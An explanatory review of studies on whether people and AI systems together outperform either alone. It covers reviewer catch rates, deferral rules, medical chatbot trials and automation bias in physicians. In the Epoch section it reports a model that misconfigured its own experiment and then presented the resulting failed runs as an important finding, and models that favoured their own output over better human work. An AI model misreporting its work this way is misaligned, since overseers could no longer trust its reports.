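Still, people were more useful partners for the AI than a second AI was. Shi and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers to the test questions would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for people paired with either model. The people were less accurate than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. An organisation that picks reviewers by accuracy alone could easily miss those who would correct more of the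 AI's errors.

People and Sonnet made different mistakes. On household robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people would have allowed. Sonnet was better at accepting safe instructions. It accepted 15 that people needlessly refused, while people accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. In conversations about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly called 31 messages deceptive that people correctly judged honest, but it spotted 4 deceptive messages that people missed.

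The 12.7% figure probably overstates the opportunity in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, so they kept only question sets on which a trial model scored below 70%. They considered more than forty sets, and the most common reason for dropping one was that the AI already did too well. A single reviewer would also contribute less than a vote among three people. On questions about cultural knowledge, groups of three scored 71.0% and individuals averaged 60.2%.

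### How help from the AI changed people's answers

Other raters in the same study answered with help from an AI. In one method, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three candidates and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But help made people more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. With the three candidates, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. With Gemini's smaller questions, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong.

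People who had help from the AI gave answers more like its own. That is harmless if someone only wants their answers, but it defeats the purpose of asking them to check the AI. If they catch 20.6% of its errors, the share of questions where they can correct it falls from 12.7% to about 7%. Always choosing the right answer when either the person or the AI has it would then score about 72% instead of 78%.

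The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies on a recruitment website in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random, so the raters who had help might have differed from those who did not. However, generally weaker raters should have done worse on all the questions. The raters with help did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they were following its advice.

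A second difficulty is that the catch rate refers to answers the models gave on their own, which were not always the answers that raters saw. On factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. This may explain why the three candidates lowered people's accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points.

Shi and colleagues also describe two errors they had to correct in their data. Some unassisted questions had about seven answers instead of three, which made working without help look better than it was, because larger groups vote more accurately. On the cultural questions, their software silently discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers because people typed them in an unexpected format. That error alone accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions. Small differences between conditions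 in studies like this one deserve some suspicion, but a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is not small.

The raters' choices give some idea of what went wrong. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another of the three was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about users' preferences. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they probably found the justification for its top answer more convincing. Gemini's method seldom left people much to work out for themselves. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

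An earlier study led by one of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found a milder version of this problem. It compared more than 420 members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, people alone scored 28.4%, the model alone 37.7%, and people who saw the model's two most likely answers 38.3%.

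The result looks like complementarity, but people gained mainly by adopting the model's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. Unlike the people in Shi and colleagues' study, they did not become worse at catching the model's errors, so it is still uncertain how often AI help makes people worse at this.

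Xu and colleagues also tried breaking questions into smaller ones, which raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not help people detect deception. The model divided conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of its smaller questions were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Both studies are reasons to look for forms of help that leave the person's own judgement intact. Experiments on the design of reviews have tried several.

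### Why automatic selection gained almost nothing

If seeing the AI's answer makes people copy it, an organisation could collect the person's answer and the AI's separately and let software choose between them. Or it could use *deferral*, in which the system decides beforehand which cases to pass to a person and settles the others itself, as in breast screening.

A rule that chooses between the AI's answer and the person's is more accurate than the AI alone only if it replaces wrong AI answers with right human ones more often than it does the reverse. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, measure of confidence and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which makes the rules look better than they are. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources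 alone.

Across all 3,163 test questions, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and the best rule for choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 79.1%, so the rule achieved about one-twelfth of the possible gain.

The rules mostly relied on confidence, which only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. Sonnet's reported confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini, and 64% when agreement among the three people is used in place of confidence.

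Even a good measure of the AI's confidence would not be enough to decide which questions to send to a person, because people may also be wrong on the questions that are hard for the AI. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts gave the same answer. On cultural questions, the people alone were right 33 times and Sonnet alone 17 times. On logic and language puzzles, Sonnet alone was right 17 times and the people alone 11 times. Sending all of these questions to a person would have helped on the cultural questions and hurt on the puzzles.

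On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts at 39 questions that people got right, so a rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer every time.

Because the signals were so weak, some rules made little use of people. One rule for choosing between people and Gemini picked Gemini on every test question and missed all 418 chances to correct it. Another sent only 54 questions to people and gained 15 corrections. Defaulting to the AI is reasonable when it is more accurate than people and its errors can't be predicted, but people then contribute nothing.

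Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it. They gave it written guidance, based on Xu and colleagues' results, about what people and AI are each good at. With the model choosing, scores averaged about one point below those of the AI alone. People's strengths in one set of tasks were apparently a poor guide to their strengths in another.

Xu and colleagues started with a harder problem. On their test questions, people scored 49.9% and the model scored 68.9%. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so the 19-point gap in accuracy implies that the model was right and people were wrong on about 28%. When only one side was right, it was the people about one time in four, compared with nearly half the time in Shi and colleagues' study. A rule that switches from the model's answer to a person's therefore has to be very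 selective.

The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 questions. A study of this size had very little chance of distinguishing such a small gain from luck. The rules left at least 93% of questions to the model. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Both studies tested online workers rather than experts, on questions that included graduate-level science. Specialists would have corrected more. The results are still discouraging for organisations that hope to get value from human checkers simply by sending them the cases the AI is unsure about.

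### Deciding and creating

Human-AI pairs were giving disappointing results before chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07). Here g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the typical experiment found augmentation, where the pair beats the person, but not complementarity, where the pair beats both the person and the AI.

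The human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 when the task was to decide between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier for a person and an AI to share. A person can supply the idea for an image while the AI fills in the details, so each does what it is better at. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a decision, and then the person made the whole decision again after seeing the AI's answer. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was also positive, at 0.22, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect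 could be harmful.

Who was stronger alone mattered even more. The pairs beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The experiment with hotel reviews and birds, described earlier, had one result of each kind. On the birds, accuracy rose from 73% for the AI alone to 90% for the pairs, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63%). On the fake reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

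Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation is also arithmetic, because the difference in accuracy between the person and the AI always equals the difference between the risk and the opportunity. When the AI is stronger, there are more questions that only the AI gets right than questions that only the person gets right, so a person who can't tell these apart will lose more than they gain by overruling it. When the person is stronger and has the final say, as people did in more than 95% of these systems, they can at least keep their own score by ignoring the AI.

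These averages are a limited guide to any particular case. The results varied widely, and almost 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks. The averages include only experiments that also measured the person and the AI separately, so they leave out work that neither can do alone. The figure of 0.64 may also be too high, because there were signs that researchers had published favourable comparisons with people alone more often than unfavourable ones.

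The experiments are also old for AI research, and few of them involved generative models. Software of that period seldom wrote better than people did, so the creative tasks may have turned out well partly because the person was the stronger partner. There were too few studies to check whether the two splits overlap in this way. If they do, the advantage would fade as models improved. *AutoAnalysis*, a later meta-analysis of generative AI studies by the same researchers, is consistent with this, since its pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

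Adding explanations or confidence scores to the AI's advice made no significant difference on average in the older experiments. Researchers had put a lot of effort into both, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest studying how to divide the work between the person and the AI instead.

### Whether the opportunity shrinks as models improve

On a fixed set of questions, people reviewing an AI's answers can raise accuracy by at most the AI's error rate. Xu and colleagues had to leave out one set of factual questions because the model already scored 98.3% on it, while people scored 81.7%. Even perfect reviewers could have added only 1.7 percentage points. For ordinary reviewers to avoid lowering accuracy, the share of the AI's errors they corrected would have had to be about 58 times the share of its correct answers they wrongly changed.

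Shi and colleagues' results can be used to compare three models on the same 240 factual questions, with the same people answering. The models were Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small, and Sonnet and Gemini, which could search the web.

| Model | Model alone | People alone | Perfect selection | Opportunity | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.9% | 80.4% | 81.7% | 73.8 points | 1.3 points |
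| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 91.2% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.2% | 80.4% | 93.3% | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |

The opportunity falls steadily as the model gets better, but the gain over the better of the two, person or model, rises before it falls. Qwen was so bad at these questions that it made sense to leave it out and ask people. Sonnet was about as accurate as the people, and combining the two gave the largest gain over the better one alone. A model at Gemini's level can find most of what people know about these questions. On the robot tasks, the opportunity also fell, from 13.9 points with Qwen to 6.8 with Gemini, but the gain over the better source did not follow the same pattern as on the questions.

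Most people do not work on a fixed set of questions, and they tend to give better models harder jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, used six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. A person would have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

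Some of the faults would be easy to miss. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the finished write-up might well have believed it.

Newer models did no better against the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met it, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which suggests that an AI may choose poorly between the two.

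In work like this, a person can still improve almost everything a model produces, because Epoch's staff can do the tasks properly and the models can't yet. But these tests did not measure complementarity, since they compared the models with a standard and did not record whether employees produced better work with a model than without one. A model doesn't help if fixing its draft takes longer than writing one from scratch.

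The opportunity can also disappear for one task while remaining large for another. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Freelance work shows a similar change on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index's main figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index began in October 2025, and The Decoder, a news site, later reported a record of 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put the figure at 41.3% in November 2026. The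 professional's work was still better on the other 58.7% of projects, which leaves people plenty to contribute, though at this rate that may not last long.

The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, the catch rate will fall as models improve, and review will stop helping sooner than the formula suggests with a fixed catch rate. The reviewer who caught 40% of errors and spoiled 2% of right answers raised a model's accuracy from 90% to 92.2%. If the same reviewer caught only 10% of the errors, accuracy would fall to 89.2%.

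## What gets lost between a member of the public and a chatbot

In most of the experiments described so far, the person and the AI worked on the same question with the same facts. But when someone asks a chatbot about a stomach pain, the chatbot has only what they type. Its medical knowledge helps only if they notice the useful part of the reply and act on it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much is lost when members of the public consult a chatbot. In their randomised trial, 1,298 UK adults each imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to their choice.

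Three groups had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that fit it. An answer counted as right if it named at least one condition on that list.

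The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no person involved. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

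*ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, an article on the German technology site heise, reports that the control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases. People using the chatbots did worse.

On average, the models' accuracy fell 26 points, from 95% to about 69%, when a participant had to explain the problem. The participants' own answers were right only half as often as the models' answers to them, a larger loss of at least 34 points.

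### Symptoms that never reached the model

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario, to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three might have pointed to gallstones.

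Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and the scenarios included irrelevant details to reproduce that difficulty. Doctors deal with it by taking a history, asking about the patient's symptoms and past health. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking any questions skips most of the history-taking.

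In one scenario, a bleed around the brain, a missing detail may explain what Bean and colleagues present as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a well-known warning sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the other three symptoms were alarming enough on their own, and one question about how the headache began would have supplied the missing detail.

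The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they focused their response on a minor term in the participant's message ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two more, they started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave further details. Another mistake was giving a participant in the UK part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Participants could sometimes recover from such errors. One participant, whose scenario was pain from a kidney stone, redirected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and then reached the right conclusion.

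### Right answers that users did not keep

In about half of the conversations where the chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 on average, and 38.7% of these were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

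The scoring makes this more surprising. The researchers asked for all relevant conditions and did not penalize wrong ones, so a participant who copied everything the chatbot suggested would have been correct about 69% of the time. Copying the whole list would be less useful in a real illness, where a patient needs to know which possibility to take seriously. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study had similar trouble choosing between an AI's candidate answers.

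The reasons for this second loss are less clear, because a transcript doesn't show what the person made of the chatbot's replies. A GP who co-wrote the study writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they came to answer. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say. Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and used them later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common these habits are.

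For a patient, choosing the right level of care usually matters more than naming the condition. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Poor communication was only part of the problem here, because the models alone chose correctly in just 56.3% of cases.

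The chatbots therefore made no measurable difference to where people would have gone for help. Even so, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of its questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores on a topic were poor predictors of how participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it answered correctly.

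An exam question gives the whole case, with the important findings already selected, and a short list of possible answers. It tests what the models could already do and leaves out both steps where information went missing. Some topics had very few questions (tinnitus had six), so the scores for individual scenarios were imprecise and might hide a weak relationship. That imprecision could not explain why participants scored so much lower than the models did on the exam.

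Simulated patients hold a conversation, which should make them a better test. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it the scenario, told it to use everyday language and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did.

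The simulated patients were also much more uniform than people. The researchers ran each pairing of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 pairings the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Scenarios that were easy for them were only slightly easier for people. For naming conditions, simulated and human performance were unrelated, so a developer could not even have used the simulation to find out which scenarios would cause people trouble.

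One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient still reads text as a language model does, so it can pick out the relevant symptoms from a page of text and keep track of a diagnosis in a long reply. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers were too forthcoming in a similar way.

Newer simulators try to copy the way people leave things out. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that sets how much the user reveals in the first message, with probabilities based on 10,965 real health conversations. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts of a case the same but varies the simulated patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. *MTDiag* (2026) uses a model trained on real users' messages to ChatGPT, so that its patients write vaguely and incompletely, as people do. These methods should make the first half of the conversation more realistic.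 But the larger loss in Bean and colleagues' trial came in the second half, and researchers still need real people to find out what someone remembers from a reply.

### Chatbots that ask questions first

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. Better medical knowledge could improve advice about where to seek care, which was a weakness of the old models. It would do little for naming conditions, because the old models already did this in 95% of cases when given the full scenario. To do better at this with real users, a newer model would have to get more information from them or explain its answer better.

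Tests without real users can't show whether newer models do this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, varied the circumstances to produce 960 responses, and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for judging a case from one message. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also attributes part of the failure to the format of the test, but that study had no human participants either, and a fair test would need them if the product depends on follow-up questions.

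The best evidence that questions help comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot, and the users described their own symptoms to it. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own questions. Each version ended by producing a list of possible diagnoses, which the researchers compared with diagnoses that some participants reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

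The four versions that asked questions were all more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by about 28% on average. The reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers may therefore not need to script the interview, as long as the model conducts one. However, the reported diagnoses may sometimes be wrong, and people who already had a diagnosis may have known which symptoms to mention.

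In Bean and colleagues' trial, more correct answers were lost after the model had named a relevant condition than before. This doesn't support Breda and colleagues' view that the poor results were largely due to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. Suppose a chatbot interviewed people well enough to name a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but they still kept only half of those answers. About 48% of their final answers would then be right, roughly what the control group achieved without a chatbot. *SymptomAI* can't show whether people would keep more, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it.

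Other studies asked users for their opinions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people with their own health questions rated a chatbot more helpful than an ordinary one if it first asked about their circumstances. They valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a plain chatbot, and others used one that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the doctor. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions.

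Among survey respondents, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Doctors who read a sample of the completed conversations also preferred the structured version, and rated 67.2% of its sessions as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% for the plain version. But the doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients'. A patient can feel well prepared without having had a thorough conversation, so satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for testing what people understood.

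*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a Google chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients before their appointments. Doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but that they corrected something or added missing information in up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off.

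Trials that record people's own decisions with newer models are still scarce. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes such a trial with 6,360 adults. They read a case, guessed the diagnosis and the level of care needed, consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and answered again. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

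A smaller trial in Pakistan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, targets both of the losses that Bean and colleagues found. One group uses an ordinary chatbot, and the other uses one that must ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything, then set out the possible conditions, how likely each one is and where to seek care. Both chatbots run on GPT-4o, so any difference between the groups will come from how the chatbot asks and answers. The researchers plan to enrol 220 people and finish in July 2027.

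## Why experts accept wrong or arbitrary advice

Members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed to use a chatbot's correct answers, whereas professionals who use AI in their own field often accept its wrong ones. These professionals also follow its recommendations on questions with no single right answer.

### How advice shapes a judgement

Suppose the hospital's scan-reading tool misses a small bleed and marks nothing. A radiologist who sees the unmarked scan before forming a view starts from "no bleed". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, known as *anchoring*, in 1974. The first number or proposal a person encounters pulls their later judgement towards it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about AI agents, compares it to a meeting where someone proposes a solution early. The others adjust it and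 argue about details, but seldom look for a different one.

The anchor then affects which evidence the expert looks for and how they interpret it. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease?* describes a study in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones, probably because a suggestion makes people favour information that fits it.

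Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues found that doctors could misread evidence they had seen themselves. According to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), an AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease into a group highly sensitive to a treatment and a less sensitive group, and recommended more doses for the first. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors, who saw the results, still judged it more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, where patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

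DHInsights calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. Lay people made the same mistake in an earlier study. It is an easy mistake to make because a doctor has more chances to see a treated patient recover in a group that gets more doses.

Advice also reduces the effort people put into checking. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify independently.

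Finally, the advice may come with reasons. Older alarms only flashed or sounded, but a language model can write a paragraph justifying its advice, which the expert can repeat to a colleague or copy into a report. An expert who already has a good argument has less reason to look for another. The same review finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

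Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't show how much each of these steps contributes.

### Physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors who have learned to evaluate AI output critically. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to have access to the original recommendations and half to have access to a set with errors planted in three of the six.

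Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 points. The adjusted estimate of the gap is 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

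These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the whole difference came from the three flawed ones, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw its advice, the gap on those cases was about 40 points among the physicians who did.

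The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. A more serious gap is that no group worked without ChatGPT's recommendations, even though the trial's aim, according to its registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, was to measure automation bias. If the physicians would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice did them no harm on average, and the difference between the groups came from the benefit of the good advice. If they would have scored 85%, the difference came entirely from the harm done by the flawed advice.

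*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made correct decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what participants achieved alone. Some of the gap in Qazi and colleagues' trial was therefore probably harm from incorrect advice.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested ratings, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the two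 measured rates for a tool that is right on 28 of 40 mammograms, or 70%.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so they showed almost no ability to tell them apart. Their review would make a 70% accurate tool worse. The very experienced group rejected 17.7% of the right suggestions and corrected only 45.5% of the wrong ones, which is just enough to make the same tool more accurate.

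A tool that is wrong in 30% of cases would probably not last long in a clinic, and radiologists might behave differently if errors were rarer. But doctors also accept wrong advice from real software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

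### Bad information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that bad information from any source makes physicians perform worse. A physician who reads an error in a textbook, or hears a wrong diagnosis from a confident colleague, may do worse too. If that explains the result, "automation bias" is the wrong name for it, since the term means favouring advice because it is automated.

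The reply is a strong criticism of the trial, which compared good and bad advice from the same source and so couldn't show whether physicians would have resisted the same errors from a person. Anchoring also supports the reply, since it occurs without AI. Viñas and colleagues' experiments don't refute the reply either, unless doctors would have been more sceptical of the same patient labels from a human specialist.

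A better experiment would keep the advice the same and vary its stated source. Researchers could write one right and one wrong recommendation for each case, then randomly tell physicians that it came from ChatGPT, a specialist colleague or a medical reference work. Another group would get no advice. If wrong advice lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with no advice, whatever the stated source, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it lowered accuracy by 20 points when attributed to ChatGPT but only 8 when attributed to a colleague, part of the effect would come from automation.

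The experiment should also include correct recommendations. Physicians might follow ChatGPT more often whether it is right or wrong, which would mean they trusted it more but were no worse at spotting its errors. AI advice also differs from a colleague's in more than its label. A model may write a longer and more fluent argument than a busy specialist would, so a second version of the experiment should vary the writing too. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

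Rodman and Zwaan make a related argument in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. As *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises it, a biased model is not automatically defective, and researchers should ask whether clinicians reason better with AI than without it. This is the test for augmentation, and doctors can pass it while still accepting many of the tool's errors.

If physicians trust any plausible advice too readily, training them on the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem.

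### Choices with no right answer

The tasks in all these experiments had known right answers, but much expert work involves choices that competent people could make either way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make these choices themselves.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. The participants used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

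*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices that each analysis involved before the recommendation. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare adjusted productivity levels or use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time. They could assess all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and weight farms equally or by production.

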